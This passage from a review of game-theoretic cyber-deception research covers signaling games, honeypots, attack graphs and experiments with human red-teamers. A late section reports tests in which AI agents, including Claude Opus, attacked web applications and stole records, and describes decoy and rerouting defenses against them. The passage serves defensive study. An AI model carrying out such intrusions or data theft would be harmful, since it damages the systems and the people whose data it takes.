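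The two-round game with 40% intruders has an equilibrium in which 37.5% of the intruders wait, but the procedure never reaches it. If the defender starts by trusting everyone who behaved well, all the intruders wait. The defender then updates its belief and refuses everyone, so all the intruders take the files in round one. The defender goes back to trusting the users who remain, and the cycle repeats forever.

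Huang and Zhu are more careful in the 2019 paper, where they accept an approximate equilibrium if they can't guarantee an exact one. In an approximate equilibrium, no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy. They also let beliefs depend on the current state instead of the whole history, which greatly reduces computation. If each player has two actions per stage, there are about 16.8 million possible histories after twelve stages, while the number of states may stay at four or five.

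To make this saving, the defender must be equally suspicious of two users at the same privilege level, even if one behaved much more strangely on the way there. Kreps and Wilson's theorem doesn't cover players who are limited in this way, so an exact equilibrium may not exist here.

When a player takes an action that neither type was expected to take, the 2019 paper resets the belief to the original prior. In the twelve-step example, a user could reduce suspicion from 57% to 1% by taking such an action. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium as defined earlier allows this, but it is a strange rule for a security team. Keeping the most recent belief would be just as simple.

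*Adaptive Strategic Cyber Defense for Advanced Persistent Threats in Critical Infrastructure Networks* (Huang and Zhu, 2018) avoids the loop by reducing the belief to a count. Huang and Zhu object that players in a signaling game receive a payoff only once, so the game doesn't capture how an intrusion moves from stage to stage. In their model, the user's type is a threat level between 0 and 1. The defender starts with an average estimate of 1/3 and counts how many of the user's actions are suspicious. After s suspicious actions out of n, the estimate is (1 + s)/(3 + n). Two suspicious actions raise it to 60%, and two harmless ones lower it to 20%. After twelve actions there are only 13 possible counts, so backward induction is easy.

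The shortcut works because the defender assumes that a user's threat level is the probability that the user acts suspiciously, whatever strategy intruders follow. A patient intruder could exploit this assumption by staying quiet at first. If every intruder did so, quiet behavior would be no evidence of innocence, but the defender's estimate would still fall from 33% to 20%.

### From a phishing email to a chemical plant

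Huang and Zhu illustrate their game with a three-stage attack on a chemical plant.

In the first stage, a user sends an email to an employee, the chief executive or an avatar (a fake profile). The defender can protect the employees' computers or the chief executive's, but not both. An intruder ends up in a honeypot if he writes to the avatar, or if he writes from outside to someone whose computer is protected. Otherwise he takes over the recipient's computer.

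After the second stage, the escalation game, the user's privilege level depends on which computer he controls, whether he asks for more rights and whether the defender grants them. An intruder in the honeypot gains no privileges, whatever he does.

In the last stage, the user may gain access to the plant's sensors, and the defender decides whether to spend resources on monitoring. The privilege level from the second stage determines which sensors an intruder can falsify. The plant is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated factory that engineers use as a standard test.

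For this case, the chapter gives the payoffs as symbols rather than numbers and reports no equilibria. Huang and Zhu solved a modified version in the 2019 paper, replacing email protection with staff training. In the last stage, the user chooses whether to encrypt commands to the sensors, which legitimate users also do for privacy.

Their intruder avoids shutting down the plant, because that would expose him. In one simulated attack, he doubles the readings of two sensors, so the plant keeps running but earns less. After he loses access to the second sensor, the plant takes about 13 hours to return to normal.

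The results depend strongly on the early stages. The more suspicious the defender is at the start, the less likely the intruder is to reach the two highest privilege levels. Keeping the intruder from gathering useful information before the attack raises the defender's payoff by up to 41% and lowers the intruder's by up to 38%. Huang and Zhu conclude that waiting until the last stage to respond is usually too late.

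The intruder may also be uncertain about the defender. In the last stage, he attacks less often once he believes that the defender is more likely than not to be sophisticated. Both types of defender can then spend less on monitoring, so a primitive defender benefits from the possibility that it is sophisticated. Huang and Zhu report that, over all three stages, hiding the defender's type cuts a sophisticated defender's loss from the intruder's disguise by up to 64%, but their figures, $55,570 and $35,570, imply a cut of 36%.

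In this case the defender does best when both sides know each other's types, and Huang and Zhu call full knowledge of the user the most effective defense. But more knowledge doesn't always help the player who has it. In an exercise in their chapter, each player gets 18.5 when neither knows which of two situations they are in. If only the first player knows, and the second is aware of this, the first player gets 12. The second player expects the first to use the knowledge and chooses a safer action, which leaves both worse off.

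A longer game also needs more data. Listing every payoff in the three-stage version would take 232 entries, compared with 16 for the escalation game, although formulas reduce the number an analyst has to estimate. Huang and Zhu say the main challenge of their approach is choosing the payoffs and possible actions at each stage.

### When the target is unknown

An intruder's type can also be his goal. *Using signaling games to model the multi-step attack-defense scenarios on confidentiality* (Lin, Liu and Jing, 2012) studies a repeated game with signals in both directions. The attacker has a secret list of target machines, and the defender has secretly protected some machines. Because neither knows the other's secret, the defender may spend resources protecting machines that aren't on the list, and the attacker may waste time on a machine that is well defended.

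Each alert from an intrusion detection system is a signal about which target the attacker wants. For example, suppose he wants one of three servers, each equally likely, and an alert comes from a machine that he would pass through 60% of the time on the way to the first server but only 20% of the time on the way to either of the others. The chance that he wants the first server then rises from 33% to 60%, and the defender can move protection there before he arrives. A defender who knows only that someone is an intruder wouldn't know which server to protect.

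The number of types grows quickly if any combination of machines can be a target. Ten machines allow 1,024 possible target lists, and 20 allow more than a million. The defender's protections multiply the possibilities in the same way. A practical version would have to limit the lists, perhaps to groups of machines that hold the same kind of data. Lin and colleagues also consider only attacks on confidentiality, so their model doesn't cover a saboteur like the one in the chemical plant.

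### When the intruder's position is unknown

In Huang and Zhu's game, the defender knows which computer the user has reached and is unsure only of the user's intentions. In many real intrusions, the defender doesn't know which machines are compromised.

A persistent intrusion can be modeled as a partially observable stochastic game, in which the state changes from round to round and at least one player sees only clues to it. In the one-sided version, one player sees everything and the other has to form beliefs. Horák, Zhu and Bošanský used such a game for defensive deception in *Manipulating Adversary's Belief* (2017). As Huang and Zhu describe it, the defender engages with the attacker and steers him away from his goal without his noticing. *The Partially Observable Games We Play for Cyber Deception* (2018) divides knowledge the same way, since only the deceiver knows the servers.

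In *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019), the hidden state is the set of infected machines. The attacker starts with one infected machine and tries to reach a target at the lowest cost. In each round he chooses a path from any infected machine to the target and infects every machine on that path unless the defender intervenes.

Unlike a model that tracks a single position, this game can represent an intruder who loses one machine and continues from another. However, it takes a lot of computation. In a network of 20 machines, 18 lie between the starting point and the target, and any combination of them could be infected. That gives 262,144 possible states, and a full belief must include a probability for each. Recording only each machine's separate chance of infection would take just 18 numbers, but would lose information about which machines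 tend to be infected together.

Analysts therefore rely on approximations, and *The Partially Observable Games We Play for Cyber Deception* lists three. The original proof for one of them, heuristic search value iteration, covered only games in which players discount the future, so that a gain in the next round is worth less than the same gain now. Discounting suits a persistent intruder poorly. At 5% a day, a prize 197 days away would be worth less than 0.01% of the same prize today, which would give the intruder little reason to wait. At 1% a day, it would be worth about 14%.

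Assuming that only one player is uncertain also makes the problem much simpler, because the player who sees everything can work out what the other believes. If both were uncertain, each would need beliefs about the other's beliefs, and the infinite regress that Harsanyi avoided would return in a new form.

### An intruder who moves between inspections

Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, reduce the burden by giving up belief updates. They use an attack graph, a map of how an intruder can get from one compromised point to the next. The intruder is already inside, and the defender assumes it is equally likely to be at any point except the targets. The defender chooses a fixed number of points to protect and then returns at random times, and the intruder moves between these visits.

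If the intruder takes steps at an average rate λ and the defender returns at an average rate μ, the chance that he completes at least n steps before the next return is

(λ / (λ + μ))ⁿ

Kouam and Rass set λ = 2 and μ = 1. The second column follows their example, and the third shows what happens if the defender returns twice as often:

| Steps to the target | Intruder twice as fast | Equal speeds |
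|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44.4% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 13.2% | 3.1% |
| 12 | 0.8% | 0.02% |

More frequent returns therefore help most against long routes. But each figure covers only one interval between returns. Even if an intruder on an unprotected five-step route had to start again after each return, they would have a 94% chance of getting through within 20 intervals. The risk accumulates over repeated attempts, so minimizing it for one interval doesn't show how soon an intrusion will succeed.

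Kouam and Rass compare attackers who see the protected points, attackers who know nothing about them and attackers who hold uncertain beliefs. They tested the best placements on maps of two robots and a deliberately vulnerable computer network called Unguard. With five protected points, the results for one of the robots and for Unguard were:

| System | Intruder's success, best placement | Intruder's success, protecting shortest routes |
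|---|---|---|
| MiR100 mobile robot | 2.5% | 16.7% |
| Unguard network | 9% | 27.5% |

On the MiR100, the best placement was the same whatever the attacker knew, because most routes pass through a few bottlenecks. On Unguard, which has four largely separate lines of attack and no single bottleneck, the best placement depended on what the attacker knew.

The defender's problem is still hard to solve. Kouam and Rass call it strongly NP-hard, citing work on a broader class of problems. If they are right, no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. When the attacker has no information, they compare every possible placement. Unguard has 28 points that aren't targets, which gives 98,280 ways to protect five of them and about 13 million ways to protect ten.

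Their simplifications leave out much of how each side forms and influences beliefs during an intrusion. Sensors always detect an intruder who reaches them, but the defender learns nothing from an alert before choosing the next placement, so evidence never accumulates.

The defender in Kouam and Rass's model also never randomizes, because they think security teams need clear instructions. This can make attacks more likely to succeed. In their small example, two short routes each give the attacker an 80% chance of success, a longer one gives a 35% chance, and the defender can protect one point. An attacker who sees the protection takes an unprotected short route and succeeds 80% of the time. If the defender protected one of the two short routes at random and kept the choice secret, an attacker who knew the probabilities would succeed only 40% of the time.

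### When to replace a deception

A deception becomes less effective over a long intrusion. *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage* (Yang and Zhu, 2025) models a defender who plans at two levels. At the lower level, the defender and the attacker play a game with many stages while one deception is in place. Both see where the attacker is, but the attacker doesn't know which deception he faces and updates his belief as the game proceeds. At the upper level, the defender decides when to switch to a new deception. The defender can switch only a limited number of times and can use each deception only once.

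Yang and Zhu measure a deception by its window of superiority, the period during which the attacker's belief in the true deception stays below a threshold. The defender gets no payoff from that deception while the belief is above the threshold. Suppose the attacker starts with a 10% belief, each interaction multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the threshold is 50%. His belief is 46% after five interactions and 56% after six, so the window closes at the sixth.

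They report that well-timed switches improve total rewards by at least 40% in their numerical study. However, the planning model makes switching easier than it should be, because its attacker updates his beliefs as if the deception never changed. If he became 90% sure of the first deception and divided the rest equally between two others, his belief in each of those would start at only 5%. The second deception would then last until the eighth interaction, longer than the first. A real attacker who had just found one trap would probably look harder for the next.

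Yang and Zhu first solve the lower level for a fixed deception and then choose the switches, so the attacker in their solution can't respond to the switching plan. Solving the levels separately keeps the calculation manageable. With ten possible positions, five deceptions and up to three switches, the plan needs at most 6,400 entries per stage. With ten deceptions, it would need up to 409,600, because it also has to record which deceptions the defender has already used.

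### When two stages are enough

A two-stage model is a sound approximation if the contact ends with the defender's reply. Many attackers send the same phishing email to thousands of people, take what they can from those who respond and leave. They have no later position to protect, and there is little evidence for the defender to accumulate.

A one-shot model can also work for a longer contact if the evidence never changes the defender's decision. In the twelve-step example with the original payoffs, the defender permits requests through the ninth step, so the one-shot model's recommendation is correct up to and including that step. With a valuable target behind the request, the recommendation is wrong from the fifth step on. The defender therefore needs to know the stakes before deciding how many steps to leave out of the model.

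A two-stage model can sometimes account for later gains too. If an intruder who gets past the defender has a fixed chance of reaching the target, the analyst can add the expected value of the later gain to the payoffs, as in the example where a permit was worth 54. This fails when the later gain depends on what the defender has come to believe, as it does in the two-round game.

Bai and Bai (2025), in *Equilibrium Strategy of Attack and Defense in Computer Networks*, combine several stages, signals and a moving-target defense in one model. In simulations with eight units of security resources, the defender's average payoff is −0.95 under this model, −4.06 under a single-stage model in which the defender commits first, and −20.10 if the defender spreads resources evenly. The single-stage model thus achieves about 84% of the longer model's improvement over an even spread. The remaining 16%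 can't be attributed to the extra stages alone, because the longer model also adds signals and a moving target.

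## Do real attackers behave as the equilibria predict?

Most of the results so far come from calculations, or from simulations in which the attacker behaves as the model assumes. Fewer studies use people, or more recently AI agents, as attackers.

### Warnings that most players ignored

In *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception*, Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) tested the warning rule of Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues in an online game. Each player acted as an employee stealing data from company computers. On every turn, security analysts watched two of six computers. The player saw each computer's reward, penalty and probability of being watched, then picked one. A message might then warn that an analyst was monitoring that computer, and the player chose whether to attack or withdraw.

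The players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and earned $1 plus 2 cents per point, with a cap on the bonus. Each played four rounds of 25 turns in one of three groups:

| Group | Players | Predicted attack rate | Actual attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 96 | 100% | 98.4% |
| Warnings, some of them false | 98 | 33% | 79.4% |
| The same, with the share of false warnings shown | 96 | 33% | 81.1% |

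The rule sends a warning at every monitored computer and at about half of the unmonitored ones. The prediction of 33% assumes that players withdraw at every warning and attack otherwise. But they attacked after nearly three-quarters of the warnings. Telling them how often the warnings were false made no significant difference, and neither did practice over the four rounds.

The defender cares most about how often players attack unmonitored computers. With warnings, players attacked on about 80% of their visits to these computers, compared with nearly 100% without warnings and a predicted 50% with them. The warnings therefore achieved roughly two-fifths of the predicted reduction.

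Much of this need not be irrational, because the rule sends just enough false warnings to make the average payoff from attacking after a warning zero. One computer in the first round was worth 8 points, carried a penalty of 5, and had an analyst watching it 51% of the time. In 100 visits, a player would see about 51 true warnings, 32 false ones and 17 visits without a warning. The player would earn about 137 points over those visits whether they obeyed every warning or ignored them all.

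The predicted rate therefore depends on Xu and colleagues' assumption that an indifferent attacker withdraws. The experiment contradicts that assumption, but attacking every time was also a best reply. The scores fit this reading, since players who saw warnings gained less from unmonitored computers and lost less at monitored ones, and total points did not differ between the groups. This agrees with the theorem that the best warning rule leaves the attacker's payoff unchanged.

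A sharper test would send fewer false warnings, so that players lost points on average by ignoring them.

### Choosing from memory

Indifference doesn't explain why players attacked after almost 75% of warnings rather than 50% or 10%. Cranford and colleagues use instance-based learning, a theory in which people judge an option by the outcomes they remember from similar situations. Their simulated player gives more weight to recent memories. Ignoring random noise and differences between situations, the weight of a memory from t turns ago is proportional to 1/√t. The simulated player attacks if the weighted average of the remembered outcomes is above zero.

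Suppose a player won 8 points by attacking after a warning four turns ago, then lost 5 the same way on the last turn. The weights are 1/2 and 1, so the average is

(½ × 8 − 1 × 5) / 1½ = −0.67

and the player withdraws. But Cranford and colleagues propose that people also remember what they expected to happen. If the player had expected to gain 3 points each time, those expectations enter the average as well:

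(½ × 8 + ½ × 3 − 1 × 5 + 1 × 3) / 3 = 1.17

The player attacks again despite the recent loss. Cranford and colleagues describe this as a form of confirmation bias, in which an optimistic expectation reduces the effect of contrary evidence.

An earlier version of the model, which stored only real outcomes, attacked after nearly 50% of warnings. With stored expectations, the model came close to the players' rate. It also reproduced the wide spread among players, almost half of whom attacked on more than 95% of turns. Cranford and colleagues had revised the model to represent players better, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The model also attacked too rarely when it included the displayed share of false warnings, and matched people better without it.

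### Warnings adapted to each player

If people stop believing warnings after catching a few false ones, a defender might regain their trust by sending only true warnings for a while. In *Adaptive Cyber Deception*, Cranford, Aggarwal and colleagues tried this with 99 players. All warnings in the first ten turns were true. Before each later block of ten, a program used the player's past wins, losses and withdrawals to estimate how likely the player was to attack after a warning. It chose a truthful block if the attacks this was predicted to prevent later outweighed the extra attacks it would allow now.

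Players attacked less often than under the fixed rule, but the defender did only marginally better. During a truthful block, no warning protects the unmonitored computers, so losses in those blocks offset some of the benefit of restored trust.

The average also combines two very different groups. The memory model closely matched the 56% of players who attacked on fewer than 95% of turns. The other 44% kept attacking even though the program gave them almost nothing but truthful blocks. In a survey afterward, about 23% of this group said they ignored the warnings, and another 10% said they always attacked.

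These players are better evidence against the assumption that attackers are rational than anything in the first experiment, because ignoring a true warning always loses points. At the computer in the example above, a player who obeyed only true warnings would average 3.9 points per visit, while one who ignored them would average 1.4. At 1 cent per point, the difference is about 2.5 cents per visit, which is substantial over 100 turns when the basic payment is $1. But a player who attacks every time still sees the score rise, and so isn't forced to reconsider the warnings.

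*Accounting for Uncertainty in Deceptive Signaling for Cybersecurity*, by Cranford, Ou and colleagues, reports a later experiment in which players could miss a warning or perceive one that the defender had not sent. Their behavior changed in a different direction from the one the memory model predicted, and the researchers revised the model again. A defender can use such a model to describe attackers already observed, but its predictions about a new kind of warning need testing before the defender relies on them.

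### Professionals facing decoys

Online workers playing for cents may behave differently from trained intruders. *The Tularosa study* recruited more than 130 red-teamers, professionals whom companies hire to attack their networks and find weaknesses. Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues describe it as the largest such experiment on this group that they know of.

Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analyzed 123 of the participants. Each spent a day attacking an identical copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. For half the groups, the network also contained 50 decoys, which answered scans much as real machines did but could not be broken into. The researchers told some participants that the network might contain deception, whether or not it did.

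| | No decoys, not told | No decoys, told | Decoys, not told | Decoys, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful exploits reported, average | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Detected uses of one common exploit on real machines, average | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |

Decoys hindered the participants. Of the commands that named a specific machine's address, 52% included the address of a decoy. Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys.

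The evidence on stolen data is less firm. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found signs that 13 participants without decoys had copied valuable files, compared with 6 who faced decoys. They call this difference significant in their discussion, but its p-value of 0.055 is just above the usual 0.05 cutoff. They also compared many measures and left out most of the nonsignificant results for lack of space, so a few of the reported differences may be due to chance.

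Decoys still worked on participants who had received the notice about the deception. They touched their first decoy after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for those who had not received it, perhaps because they were looking for the deception. Fewer of them went on to attempt a login on a decoy (11 people, compared with 22). These results support Carroll and Grosu's conclusion that camouflage can remain worthwhile when attackers know about it.

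The experiment does not support the threshold at which honeypots deter attacks. With Pawlick and Zhu's payoffs, an attacker who knew that half the machines were decoys would withdraw. The red-teamers kept attacking, but the researchers were paying them to do so, and they lost only time on decoys. If an attacker lost 1 instead of 22 by attacking a honeypot, and still gained 15 from a real machine, he would attack whenever more than about 6% of the machines were real. The experiment measured delay and confusion, which the simple honeypot game leaves out, but could not measure deterrence.

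Newer studies examine individual attackers more closely. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (2025) presents data from three experiments, each with 19 or 20 skilled attackers who spent two eight-hour days on a simulated company network. The data include keystrokes, commands and network traffic. *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025) reports a statistical link between these attackers' answers on psychological scales and their measured skill. Samples of this size are better suited to studying how people make decisions than to comparing defenses, because only large differences between defenses would be detectable.

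### AI agents as attackers

The strongest test on AI attackers combines decoys with a second defense. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI model reads a web application's source code before any attack and plans fake pages and passwords. When a visitor uses a decoy, or sends an obvious attack to a place the plan marks as risky, a router diverts all the visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 compromised 26 of 40 test applications without this defense and 5 with it. ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions, compromised 20 of 40 without the defense and none in 31 valid runs with it. On 20 applications that were not used to design the system, ARTEX's total fell from 15 to none. In about half of the defended runs, ARTEX's attack worked on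 the copy, so the defense had diverted the attack without stopping it.

That result doesn't separate the effect of the bait from the effect of the rerouting. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) includes a comparison that helps separate them, though it used a much smaller AI model and a single mock service. The agent stole records in all 20 sessions when the service leaked a real key. It stole none in 20 sessions with the leak closed, and none in 20 more with a fake key in the leak's place. The fake key therefore prevented no more thefts than closing the leak did, but it exposed the agent in 19 of those sessions.

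Ghifiardi also found a problem with the honeypot models' basic assumption that only intruders touch a decoy. In one trial, an AI agent working for a legitimate user already had the correct key, but it picked up and used the fake one and lost its access. If legitimate agents do this often, a touched decoy can be a false alarm, and the defender must again weigh probabilities, as in the escalation game.

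### Where the numbers come from

Even a perfectly rational attacker would follow the predicted equilibrium only if the analyst had the attacker's payoffs right. In *From Reconnaissance to Response*, Hossain and Calboreanu (2026) object that signaling models of deception, such as Carroll and Grosu's game, use arbitrary payoffs with no link to measured vulnerabilities or financial losses. They also object that these models update beliefs from fixed probabilities set in advance, whereas a security team receives a continuous stream of alerts.

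Their alternative takes its numbers from the 2023 attacks on two casino companies, MGM Resorts and Caesars Entertainment. The defender should isolate the network once the probability of an attack exceeds

cost of isolation / (chance that the attack succeeds × expected loss)

With a cost of $15 million, a 73.9% chance of success and an expected loss of $92.58 million, the system isolates the network when the probability of an attack exceeds 21.9%. If that probability starts at 2%, and alerts occur in 90% of attacks and 3% of normal periods, one alert raises it to about 38%, so the system would isolate the network immediately.

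The first objection is fair because most of the payoffs in this literature are chosen for illustration. But these replacements are less empirical than they look. The formula uses the estimated $15 million ransom that Caesars paid as the cost of isolating a network, and a rescaled severity score of 73.9% as the rate at which attacks succeed. The expected loss is an annual average that already includes this 73.9%, so the formula counts it twice. Using the average loss from a single breach instead, about $113.5 million under Hossain and Calboreanu's assumptions, would lower the threshold to about 18%.

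In their sensitivity test, the threshold drops to 7.3% if isolation costs $5 million and rises to 51.1% if it costs $35 million. At the higher cost, a single alert would no longer be enough to justify isolation.

The second objection applies to one-shot games but not to Huang and Zhu's longer ones, in which players update their beliefs at every stage. Hossain and Calboreanu's update, like the count of suspicious actions described earlier, does not account for intruders changing their behavior to avoid alerts. Hossain and Calboreanu acknowledge that they still assume a rational attacker and a fixed cost of isolation.

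Better information about the odds may not bring attackers' behavior closer to equilibrium. Cranford and colleagues told their players the probability that each computer was monitored, which a real intruder would have to find out, and the players still attacked far more often than the equilibrium predicts. The honeypot game treats the share of decoys as common knowledge, but participants in the Tularosa study learned at most that deception was possible.

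### When each side sees a different game

In a signaling game, the players agree on the possible types and their odds. In a hypergame, each side instead has its own version of the game, which may leave out some of the other's options, and chooses the best move within that version. Wan, Cho and colleagues (2021) apply this idea to persistent intrusions in *Foureye*, where the defender uses deception to influence how the attacker sees the game. They tested the model in simulations, so we can't learn from it how people form these views.

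The difference matters most when an attacker has never considered that a machine might be fake. In a signaling game, this attacker's prior probability that the machine is fake is zero. Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero, so however many attacks fail, the attacker has to explain the failures in some other way.

Tularosa offers some evidence of this. Two of its four groups had a mistaken or incomplete picture of the network: those who faced decoys without notice, and those who received the notice on a network without decoys. The first group produced 3,015 failure messages from one common exploit, while each of the other groups produced about 1,100, though the difference was not statistically significant. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that the first group kept retrying because they blamed themselves or their tools. Participants in that group were also significantly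 more likely than the control group to describe the network as secure.

The second group's results provide less support. Some members blamed their failures on deception that did not exist, and one complained of spending most of the day "going down rabbit holes". But the researchers found no statistically significant effect of the notice alone. They suspect that the simulated network had too few of the ordinary faults that a suspicious attacker could mistake for traps.

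A hypergame can represent all four groups, but the analyst has to specify what each side believes the game to be, as well as the real payoffs. This worsens the problem of arbitrary numbers and makes the model harder to refute, since almost any behavior is a best reply to some mistaken view of the situation. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (Zhu, 2025) relaxes the assumptions further by having language models reason for both players, and uses a phishing attack as its example. Such a model can produce more varied behavior than a rational player, but someone would still have to compare that behavior with real attacks.

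### How useful an inexact model can be

One reply to the complaint about payoffs is that a defender rarely needs exact values and only has to know whether the recommendation changes within the plausible range. In the escalation game with 10% intruders, the defender should permit requests as long as the threshold 2r1 / (2r1 + r0 + r2) is above 10%. With r1 = 2, this is true when r0 + r2, the amount at stake when the user is an intruder, is below 36. The sum was 10 in the original example, so an analyst could underestimate the stakes by a factor of three and still give the right advice.

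The reply is weaker for a defender with barely enough honeypots to deter an attack, although a sensitivity test would at least reveal the danger. In Hossain and Calboreanu's example, the test shows that the decision after one alert depends on a cost they have not measured.

These checks usually vary the payoffs but still assume a rational attacker. The experiments suggest varying the attacker's behavior too. In the earlier example of a target protected on 30% of visits, warnings were supposed to raise the defender's average payoff from −6.4 to −3.25. If attackers ignored 72% of warnings, close to the rate among Cranford and colleagues' players, the payoff would rise only to about −5.5.

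This calculation also bears on a second reply, that a model can guide the design of a defense without predicting exact rates. Gonzalez (2019) argues that game theory requires abstractions that isolate the strategic issue of interest, and on this view a simplified attacker is not in itself a defect. The warnings in the example still help, as the model predicts, and in the experiment they reduced attacks on unmonitored computers. But the size of the benefit often decides whether a defense is worth having. If running the warning system cost the defender 2 per visit, the model's predicted gain of 3.15 would justify it, but a gain of 0.9 would not.

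Designers can also replace the model of a rational attacker with one fitted to data. Cranford and colleagues report that early attempts did slightly better than the standard rules against human players. But the researchers could record those players' earlier choices, and a company seldom has a comparable history for an intruder.

The sharper predictions remain largely untested. The Tularosa Study tested only a network without decoys and one in which half the machines were decoys, so it can't show whether attacks stop suddenly at a threshold. The warning experiments didn't let the defender break the announced rule. To test the honeypot threshold, researchers would need to vary the share of decoys, penalize attacks on them, and let participants choose not to attack.
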